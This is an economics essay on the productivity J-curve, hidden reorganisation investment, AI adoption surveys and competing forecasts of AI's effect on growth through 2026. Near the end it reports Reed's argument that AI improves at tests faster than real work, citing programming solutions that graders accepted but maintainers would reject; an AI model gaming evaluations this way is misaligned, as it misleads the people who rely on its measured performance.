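Part of the delay before a new technology raises productivity may be a measurement error. A company that adopts AI usually has to retrain people and change how they work, just as factory owners had to rearrange their machines to get the most from electric motors. National statisticians record the cost of these changes but not the value of the new skills and working methods, so measured productivity can fall while the company is becoming more capable. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) sets out when this error should appear and reverse, and estimates its size for computers and software. Its argument is the main reason to think that flat productivity figures could hide existing gains from AI.

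### An asset missing from the accounts

Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* compares two projects. If a company pays some of its employees to put up an office building, accountants count the building as output. If the same employees redesign the company's work around AI, accountants record their wages as an expense and count no output, although the new way of working will be useful for years. The company's measured output is therefore too low during the redesign. Afterwards, the redesign helps produce goods but isn't counted as capital, so the company's workers and machines look more productive than they are. On a graph, the error in measured productivity first falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

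Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and it has five of them spend two years redesigning its methods instead. In the third year all five return to production, and the new methods raise output to 108 units.

| Year | Units made | Hidden investment | Total output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0.95 |
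| 2 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 108 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year, although everyone works as well as before. If the redesign is worth what it cost, the company still produces the equivalent of 100 units, counting the redesign as output. In the third year measured productivity rises by about 14%, from 0.95 to 1.08, but total output has risen by only 8%.

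Even 8% overstates the improvement in methods. The company put ten units' worth of work into the redesign, and that investment has to earn a return, as a machine would. If interest and wear come to three units a year, then three of the eight extra units are an ordinary return on that earlier work, and the other five are a gain in total factor productivity.

Measured productivity can jump after a dip even if the technology is useless. If the redesign had achieved nothing, the five workers would have gone back to making one unit each, and measured productivity would still have risen by 5.3%. During the first two years, the figures are the same whether the redesign is successful or useless, so a dip is not evidence that a payoff will follow.

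National figures dip only if many companies redesign at about the same time. If companies like this one employed a tenth of the workforce and all started together, measured national productivity would fall by 0.5%. The dips and jumps would largely cancel out if as many companies finished each year as started.

### When official growth is too low and when it is too high

In symbols, the standard calculation of growth in total factor productivity is:

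g = y − a × k − b × n

- g is official growth in total factor productivity.
- y, k and n are the growth rates of measured output, measured capital and hours worked.
- a and b are the shares of measured output that go to the owners of capital and to workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add hidden investment to output and the accumulated stock of hidden assets to capital. Rearranged, their equation for corrected growth is:

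g* = (1 − h) × (g − c × u) + h × i

- g* is corrected growth in total factor productivity.
- h is hidden investment as a share of total output, measured and hidden together.
- i is the growth rate of hidden investment.
- u is the growth rate of the stock of hidden assets.
- c is the income those assets earn, as a share of measured output.

The term h × i adds the output that statisticians missed, and c × u subtracts the growth that came from hidden assets, which the official calculation wrongly credits to better methods.

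Suppose hidden investment is 5% of total output and growing by 20% a year. The stock it has built up is still small, so it earns 2% of measured output, and it is growing by 10% a year. If official growth is 1%, corrected growth is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.05 × 20, or 1.76%. Some years later, hidden investment has stopped growing, but the stock earns 10% of measured output and is still growing by 5% a year. If official growth is then 1.5%, corrected growth is 0.95 × (1.5 − 0.5), or 0.95%. Official growth has therefore risen from 1% to 1.5% while corrected growth has fallen from 1.76% to 0.95%.

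In practice nobody can observe what hidden assets earn. For their estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that the hidden stock grows as fast as measured capital, and they treated whatever workers do not receive as capital's share. The equation then becomes:

g* = (1 − h) × g + h × (i − k)

Official growth is too low only if i − k is larger than g. However much companies invest in reorganisation, that investment has to be growing considerably faster than their stock of buildings and machines. Once it settles down, the understatement ends.

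### Finding hidden assets in share prices

Investors may pay for hidden assets even though these don't appear in company accounts. If a company owns $1 million of equipment and its shares and debt are worth $3 million together, investors presumably expect profits from something besides the equipment.

In the working paper behind the article, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018, revised 2020) applied this idea to listed American companies. They compared the companies' market value with their reported assets from 1962 to 2017, using about 268,000 company-years of data. Each dollar of ordinary assets added about a dollar to a company's value, while each dollar of accumulated research and development added between $1.51 and $2.84, depending on what else they took into account. This suggests that research comes with hidden assets.

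They had no such company records for computers and software, so they assumed that investors value each dollar of either at $10. This implies $9 of hidden investment for every dollar that statisticians count. An earlier study had estimated a value of about $12 for each dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4, so anything from about $4 to $20 was plausible.

On that assumption, total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. The correction for software alone raised the level by more than 12%, and the correction for computer hardware raised it by about 3%. The correction for research and development lowered it slightly, because companies had invested in research at a steady pace for decades and the two errors nearly cancelled. Lower assumed values for software gave smaller but still noticeable corrections.

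### Why the correction does not explain the slowdown

The corrected figures of Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that hidden investment does not account for the sharp drop in American productivity growth after 2004.

| Period | Official growth in total factor productivity | Corrected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% a year | 2.20% a year |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% a year | 0.71% a year |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.49 points |

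Correcting for hidden investment raises estimated growth in both periods, but more in the earlier one, so the estimated slowdown becomes larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the result could change if each dollar of software came with more hidden investment in later years than in earlier ones.

Hidden investment in computing did little to cause the weak productivity figures that puzzled Robert Solow in 1987, even though his paradox is the usual example of a J-curve. The understatement from software began in the 1990s and was largest at the end of that decade, at about 1.25 points a year, when official productivity was growing quickly.

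Like hidden investment, other kinds of mismeasurement have not explained the slowdown. Official statistics may miss improvements in quality, misjudge prices or leave out the benefit that people get from free digital services. In the first draft of the J-curve paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Syverson, which found that these errors mattered but were probably too small to account for the fall in growth. Syverson was not testing for hidden investment, so his result does not refute the J-curve.

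### What else a share price contains

Investors also pay for monopoly power. If a software company's customers have no alternative, it can charge high prices, and its shares will be worth far more than its equipment even if it has never spent anything on reorganisation. Treating the whole difference as hidden assets then overestimates how much the company has built.

Optimism causes a worse problem in the case of AI. Suppose investors become convinced that AI will transform the economy and bid up the shares of companies that use it. An economist who applied the method mechanically would infer, from investors' expectations alone, that those companies had already built large hidden assets and that true productivity was well above the official figure. If share prices then fell by half, much of this estimated investment would disappear, even though employees had kept all their skills. Brynjolfsson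 and colleagues assume that markets price companies correctly on average, which is easier to accept over 56 years of data than in the middle of a boom. Even over those 56 years, the value investors placed on a dollar of research varied substantially from year to year.

In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (2026), Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues applied much the same method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States between 2006 and 2020. In the United States, the official estimate of growth in total factor productivity was too low by as much as 1.6 percentage points (in 2019), and software alone accounted for up to 1.4 points. The errors elsewhere were much smaller. In Britain, the correction for organisational change peaked at 0.8 points and reversed after 2018, forming the J shape the theory predicts. In France and Japan, the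 curves were almost flat.

The estimates are sensitive to method. According to Bounfour and colleagues, the American understatement from software after 2006 peaked at 0.7 points in the original study, half of their own figure. They had no records of how much software each company owned, so they multiplied its total assets by the average share of software in its industry. They also treated surprising results unevenly. They counted the excess as hidden assets when investors appeared to value a dollar of software or research at more than a dollar, but called any value below a dollar an anomaly and replaced it with the average for all five countries. They report that setting those values to exactly one dollar would not have changed their conclusions.

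If Bounfour and colleagues' results are right, the J-curve cannot fully explain the weak productivity growth of the 2010s. Growth was weak in all five countries, but France, Germany and Japan had little hidden investment that could account for it. Bounfour and colleagues expect AI to produce a stronger J-curve in the United States than elsewhere, because American companies invest much more in AI.

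### What happens inside companies

Evidence from individual companies avoids some of these problems, because researchers can compare a company's output before and after it adopts a technology without relying on investors' opinions. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as an ordinary investment of the same cost, but over five to seven years their contribution was up to five times greater. They attributed the difference to slow, expensive changes that firms made alongside the computers.

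The pattern may have other causes. Well-run firms may both buy more computers and grow faster, and errors in yearly data blur short comparisons more than long ones. The firms also earned an ordinary return at first and a large one later, with no early dip. Still, if the result holds for AI, individual companies should see large gains within about seven years, much sooner than we would expect from the histories of electricity and steam.

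The best evidence of a dip comes from American factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, report that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. AI in factories then meant systems for tasks such as inspecting products by camera or forecasting sales, not chatbots. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, combined this survey with Census Bureau records and a second set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms, which they followed from 2012 to 2017.

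Plants that used more AI were less productive. McElheran and colleagues found that total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use, after allowing for size, industry, management practices and other technology. But plants choose whether to adopt AI, so they also looked for differences in AI use that were unrelated to how well a plant was run, using managers' answers to a question about barriers to AI. Plants whose managers did not complain of a lack of AI expertise used about 8% more AI. From this difference, they estimated that a standard deviation of additional AI use lowered productivity by about 44%.

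The 44% figure is hard to accept as it stands because it assumes that the small difference in AI use explains the whole difference in productivity between the two groups of plants. If managers who saw no lack of expertise ran slightly worse plants for some other reason, the method would attribute the shortfall to AI and magnify it roughly twelvefold. McElheran and colleagues say that the estimate applies only to plants on the margin of adopting AI and do not present it as a definitive causal effect. An earlier abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of J-shaped returns, but the December 2025 version drops that phrase.

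There were also signs of a later recovery. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These comparisons leave out businesses that did not survive, including any that AI helped put out of business. McElheran and colleagues also did not know what year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they could not say how long the dip lasts.

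Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as tracking production targets closely. Plants that used AI also held more half-finished goods and bought more robots. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the dip reflects "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)". In the example of the 100 workers, total output never fell, and better accounting would have shown this. But a factory that drops a good practice or lets half-finished goods pile up has lost real output. So even if companies do go through a J-curve with AI, productivity may be flat because the gains have not arrived, rather than because statisticians have missed them.

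### How much AI could be hiding

The J-curve paper makes a rough calculation of how much hidden investment in AI would explain slower American economic growth. From 2010 to 2017, growth was 0.55 points a year slower than before the financial crisis, which amounted to about $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies' measurable investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016. To account for the missing output, companies would have needed to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each dollar of measurable investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possible for 2017 but not for the years before, when companies spent much less on AI. They described the effect of AI on measured productivity as "small but growing".

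Spending on AI has grown enormously since then, but much of it appears in the statistics. Data centres and chips are ordinary capital, and American statisticians also count software and research as investment. They mainly miss the time people spend on training and redesign.

That time would have to grow very quickly to hide a large gain. Suppose that AI adds one percentage point to true growth every year in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one. To hide all of the first year's gain, companies would have to put about $300 billion into uncounted reorganisation. By the fifth year, they would have to put in about $1.5 trillion a year. At $150,000 per full-time worker, that is equivalent to ten million people doing nothing but training and redesign. A survey of how employees spend their working hours would easily detect that much reorganisation. A gain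 of a few tenths of a point would be much easier to hide.

### Predictions that researchers could check

Syverson writes that the understatement can last well beyond a decade, and that slow measured growth, even while AI spreads widely, does not show that AI is having no effect. He also thinks it is too early to know where AI is on the curve. Without further evidence, this attributes slow growth to a delay, and no productivity figure could disprove it. But the model also includes claims about hidden investment, which evidence could show to be false.

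If reorganisation is hiding gains, the hours companies spend on it should rise quickly for as long as the gains are missing. Statistical agencies could ask about these hours in their existing business surveys. If the hours are few or steady, hidden investment cannot explain flat productivity. Once the hours level off, official productivity growth should rise above its earlier rate. If it does not, the most likely explanation is that much of the reorganisation was a waste of money.

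Companies that started reorganising early should also recover early. If the timing that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers applies to AI, a firm that began in early 2023 should show large gains between 2028 and 2030. To test this, researchers would have to choose the firms now and include those that later fail.

A reader commenting on Syverson's essay objected that the curve may not be smooth. On this view, a company may gain nothing until it has rebuilt its whole way of working, as factory owners did with electric motors, and then gain a great deal at once. If so, averages would be misleading, and a better test would compare companies that have finished rebuilding with those halfway through.

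Faster AI research could make the dip longer. If much better models arrive every few months, a company may redesign its work for one model and have to start again for the next, so hidden investment keeps growing and measured productivity stays low. Flat productivity is therefore somewhat easier to reconcile with a speed-up in AI research, but it isn't evidence of one, because companies that kept reorganising around a useless technology would produce the same figures.

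### No J-curve for discoveries

The model concerns companies that adopt a technology and how statisticians count their output, so it does not explain why a discovery would be late. OpenAI could publish 722 mathematical manuscripts without waiting for hospitals or insurers to retrain their staff, and a security flaw exists whether or not the company that wrote the software has learned to use AI.

Laboratories have to reorganise to use AI well, and scientists may get less done while they learn, but that would be a real loss of output, like the one in the factories. Someone who counts new theorems or new drug candidates doesn't subtract the cost of training, so the accounting error central to the J-curve cannot arise. Someone who expected faster AI research to have produced more discoveries by now needs another explanation for the shortfall, such as slow experiments or models that are less capable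 than their makers believe.

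## Slow adoption or missing abilities: two readings of the small effect on the economy

AI's effect on the American economy was probably small in 2026. Uncounted work that firms put into reorganising could hide a few tenths of a percentage point of productivity growth, but a large gain would be hard to hide. Some people think the effect was small because AI can already do far more than firms have learned to use it for. Others think AI still lacks abilities that most jobs require. If the first group is right, faster AI research would change little outside the AI companies for years, because other firms are already behind in using what exists. If the second group is right, better models should bring gains soon after they arrive.

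### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, as Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports. But quarterly rates vary widely. For the business sector as a whole, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives annual rates of −1.0% for the first quarter of 2025 and 5.2% for the third.

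Productivity outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth is now back to about its average of 2.1% a year since 1947.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, judge that AI has had small effects on national productivity so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. They did most of their analysis in June. They still expect large and lasting effects, and think most of the transition lies ahead.

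If AI were raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries whose work it suits best. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted American industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services. But the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time, so it is hard to attribute the difference to AI.

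The information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centres, is a possible exception. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.68% a year since 2010. Output per worker in the whole economy rose by 2.17%, compared with an average of 1.22%.

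The information sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the data behind the blog's graph imply that each produces about four times as much as the average American worker, so the sector supplies about 7% of national output. By a rough calculation, growth six percentage points above the sector's usual rate would add about 0.4 points to national growth. Even if AI caused all of that extra growth, it would explain less than half of the improvement in the national figure.

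AI probably did not cause all of it, at least not by helping people work better. Data centres need few staff, so renting out more computing power raises the sector's output per worker even if customers gain nothing from it.

### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then widened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Joining the two series would therefore show a surge that came from the wording. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

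Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them, and TechInformed summarises the note's explanation of why they differ. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
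| Census Bureau, late 2025 | American firms that use AI | About 18% |
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | American firms that use AI | 24.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | American workers who use generative AI at work | About 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | American labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% |

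Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. Most American firms are tiny, and the Census Bureau gives a café with three staff the same weight as a bank with 30,000. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI reached 40.7% by October 2026, according to a chart by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A large firm can also truthfully report using AI if only one department does, so a survey weighted by employees will count many people who don't use it.

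Depth of use matters more for productivity, and it appears low. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but that average use was only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The Census Bureau's most recent answers on employment, from the winter of 2025–26, were similar. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms saw no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

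*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, gave slightly more positive results. Executives reported that AI had raised productivity, mainly through new products and higher demand and less through lower costs, but the measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the economy but a gain of about 30% in two particular uses. Under either explanation for the small effect, we would expect large gains in a few places and none in most.

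### Has the payoff begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve model, thinks the productivity gains from AI have begun to appear. In February 2026 the government cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so it must have taken fewer workers than first reported. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the economy was moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase". He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

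The official figures have since been less encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth in the business sector at 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024. A slowdown is not what we would expect if the gains from AI were starting to arrive, though one year proves little. Brynjolfsson is still ahead in his bet that productivity outside farming will grow by more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. Growth has averaged 2.2% for almost seven years, so he would lose only if it averaged less than about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. But much of that lead came before firms made much use of generative AI.

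The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI will match even the short computer boom of the late 1990s. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he cites a measure of productivity from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder in good times. He says it grew by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. The bank publishes that measure with its data on total factor productivity, which also subtracts growth from extra capital, so the 0.2% may not be comparable with the headline figures for output per hour.

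Frey's explanation does not depend on that number. He argues that computers sped up calculation and the search for information, where people could generally trust the result, while AI produces drafts that can be convincing but wrong. Someone accountable for the work has to check them, and Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax". Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a letter. If AI drafts it in five minutes and she needs 20 to check it, she saves 35. If she has to trace every citation and the check takes 70 minutes, she spends 15 minutes more than she would have without AI.

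Frey cites two experiments with opposite results. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, with the largest gains for beginners. Experienced programmers working on their own software projects took about 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, largely because they spent time writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the output. Support questions are fairly standard and a bad answer is easy to spot, whereas a flaw in a large program can stay hidden.

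The need to check AI's work, or "verification tax", fits both explanations of AI's small effect on the economy. Frey wants audit trails, professional standards and insurance to catch up, which is a matter of adoption. But a model that made fewer mistakes would need less checking, so the need for checking is also partly due to a missing ability, the ability to work reliably.

### The case for slow adoption

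*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the adoption account. They distinguish four processes that move at different speeds: inventing new AI methods, building products with them, individual users adopting those products, and the wider changes in firms and laws that let a technology spread. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the changes in firms and laws to take decades, because they depend on how fast people and institutions can adapt.

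They think the limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a system that a large supplier of hospital software sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. After that, hospitals have good reason to test a new system slowly, even if it is much better. Developers of self-driving cars have been similarly cautious, driving a limited number of miles, studying the failures and then expanding a little.

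Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that exam results are weak evidence of how useful a model is. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because the exam doesn't test most of that job. This is a claim about what models can do, so missing abilities could be part of the explanation even in the best-known version of the slow-adoption account.

Official bodies have made similar arguments. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) says that a minimal effect on national productivity is to be expected while adoption is low, and that the full benefits will require complementary investment. Soto and colleagues add that experiments usually measure a single task, such as how fast a programmer writes code. If the rest of the firm's work does not speed up, the firm may sell no more software than before.

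### The case for missing abilities

Dwarkesh Patel dismisses slow adoption as an excuse by comparing AI with human workers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants "manage to integrate into the economy immediately". An immigrant engineer does not need her employer to redesign its offices or wait for older managers to retire. She asks questions, reads the files, makes some mistakes and is useful within weeks or months. An AI with the same abilities could become useful just as quickly.

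In some ways, an AI worker should have an easier time than a human recruit. Patel notes that it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring people is also risky because employers cannot easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm that found one AI worker that performed well could make as many copies as it wanted.

Patel believes the main missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and next week's task will be different. A person learns each of these small skills from a few corrections. If a company has to collect data and train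 a model for each one, employing the person is cheaper.

As evidence, he points out that AI companies pay for huge numbers of practice tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet. He argues that the companies would not bother if they expected their models to learn such things on the job soon.

The comparison with immigrants is a strong argument against the view that an AI with every human ability would need 40 years to spread, as electricity did. According to the Times of Oman report, American employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 alone, so they are well practised at putting newcomers to work. But a doctor who moves to the United States usually has to pass exams and repeat hospital training before treating patients, however good she is. An AI doctor would face at least as many obstacles, and nobody has settled who would pay when it made a mistake.

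The comparison is also less informative about existing AI, which is better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Firms have jobs, managers and contracts designed for people, so a worker with roughly human abilities fits in. To gain from a system that can do 60% of an accountant's work, a firm has to split the job, give the remaining 40% to someone else and decide who checks the whole. Missing abilities can therefore be why adoption needs so much reorganisation, and each improvement in the models reduces the amount needed.

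### Revenue, freelance work and thin use

Patel proposed revenue as a measure of usefulness. He wrote that office and professional workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, that firms would spend trillions on AI that could replace them, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. If those wages are $30 trillion, that would put revenue at $3 billion. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, which shrank the gap to about 300-fold. Patel had also expected revenue from models to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and it is well ahead of that schedule.

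Sales on this scale show that many customers find AI useful and are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms cannot adopt anything quickly. But growth may be uneven. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue had stayed at about $50 billion a year for two months. Revenue is also a cost to the customers who pay it. If firms spend $100 billion on AI and it saves them $110 billion, the net gain is $10 billion, which is too small to detect in the statistics of an economy that produces about $30 trillion a year.

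The Remote Labor Index measures abilities more directly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

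A rise of this size could turn a useless tool into a useful one. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $600 for a project, and that trying an AI agent first costs $110, mostly for the time someone spends inspecting the result. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The expected cost is:

110 + (1 − success rate) × 600

At a success rate of 2.5%, the client spends $695 on average and would save money by not using the agent. At 41.3%, the average falls to $462, which is 23% less than the cost without the agent. The agent starts to save money at a success rate of about 18%. These costs are invented, but they show why a steady improvement in ability might have no effect on the economy for years and then a sizeable one. The saving at 41.3% also disappears if inspecting the agent's work costs $250.

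The index supports Patel's view of the past. When the best agent failed 39 projects out of 40, firms had a good reason not to use agents for such work, and slow management had little to do with it. Nobody can yet say how firms will respond to the improvement, because the 41.3% score came out in November 2026, after the latest adoption surveys and productivity figures.

The test also leaves out what Patel considers the hardest part of a job. Each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the agent doesn't have to learn how a particular office works or remember last month's decisions. If agents pass 80% of the projects in 2027 and firms still use AI for an hour or two a week, that result would fit both Patel's view that AI lacks the ability to learn on the job and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions are slow to adopt it.

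### Findings that would separate the two views

New firms offer the best comparison because they have no old routines to unlearn. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, firms founded around AI should produce far more per worker than established competitors and take customers from them, as new factories designed for electric motors could. If the models lack important abilities, new firms will face the same limits as everyone else and hire people to do what the models can't. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, and McElheran and colleagues found that AI was associated with larger losses at older factories. Both findings fit the slow-adoption reading, but younger firms may also differ in what they make and whom they employ. A fair test would follow every firm founded in a given year, including those that fail, and would look at profits as well as sales, because investors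 can fund rapid growth that customers would not pay for.

Researchers could also check whether gains depend on time since adoption or on the quality of the model. They could compare firms that adopted AI in 2023 with firms that adopted it in 2026, where both groups now use the same model. The first group should be well ahead if firms need years to reorganise. If abilities matter most, the two groups should be close together, and both should improve within months of a much better model's release. Early adopters may be better managed to begin with, so researchers would have to measure each firm's change from its own starting point.

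People who work alone, such as freelance translators and illustrators, are similarly useful because they need nobody's permission to change how they work. If AI could do most of their job, their output should rise quickly, and slow institutions could not explain it if it didn't.

For the economy as a whole, Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. Such a gap would show that AI had begun to affect productivity, but not why the effect had taken so long. Industry estimates are also sensitive to method. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found in its main model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the result was less robust under other assumptions about timing.

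The results may be mixed because slow adoption and missing abilities can cause each other. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs the only source of practice is the job itself. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating a contract, for example, but few complete records of people doing it. If Reed is right, firms that are slow to adopt AI keep it from learning their work, which gives them a reason to wait longer. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is some evidence against a strict version of this argument. Agents improved at a wide range of freelance work while most firms barely used them, so AI companies can evidently create some of the practice themselves.

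### How one formula gives small and large forecasts

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity disagree by a factor of almost 20, even when they use the same equation. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated the gain over ten years as:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where it pays to use AI × average cost saving

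Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. Based on a study of computer vision, he assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those. Experiments with office writers and support staff suggested that AI saves 27% of labour costs, and since labour is a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, he put the total saving at about 14.4%. Multiplying 19.9%, 23% and 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53%, because the experiments had covered easy tasks and many later ones would be harder.

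In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a range of estimates from other studies into the same formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. Separately, they forecast from history that AI would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year if it does for productivity what electricity did in the 1920s or computers did around 2000. The last two columns of the table show inputs that reproduce their median and highest results from the formula. Other combinations of inputs would give the same results.

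| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel's median | Aghion and Bunel's highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Cost saving | 14.4% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 1.24 points |

No single input differs by more than a factor of four, but the differences multiply together. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, although almost none had seen an effect so far. That is nearly 0.5 points a year, which falls between the two forecasts.

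The formula also shows why we cannot use national figures to tell slow adoption from missing abilities. Suppose AI could help with 60% of tasks and cut their cost by 22.8%, but firms used it for only one in 20 of them. The gain would be about 0.7%. It would be nearly the same if AI could help with 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 14.4%, and firms used it for nine in ten of them. Most of the remaining benefit would come from wider adoption in the first case and from better models in the second.

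Faster AI research should raise the share of tasks that AI can affect and the savings on each task, and cheaper models should make more uses profitable. The formula also leaves out new products and faster science, the main reasons people who believe in AI research acceleration expect gains much larger than those in either forecast.

### What a small economic effect implies about AI research

An AI system could be very good at AI research and poor at most jobs, since AI companies have plenty of data on their own work and little on other people's. Reed warns that even in programming, tests can overstate a model's ability. On one well-known programming test, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He expects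 AI that improves itself in isolation to get better at tests faster than at real work.

If Reed is right, a small economic effect is almost no evidence against the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but that speedup matters much less to everyone else than people who make the claim believe. They cannot consistently use Reed's argument to explain weak productivity while promising that automated research will soon transform medicine and industry.

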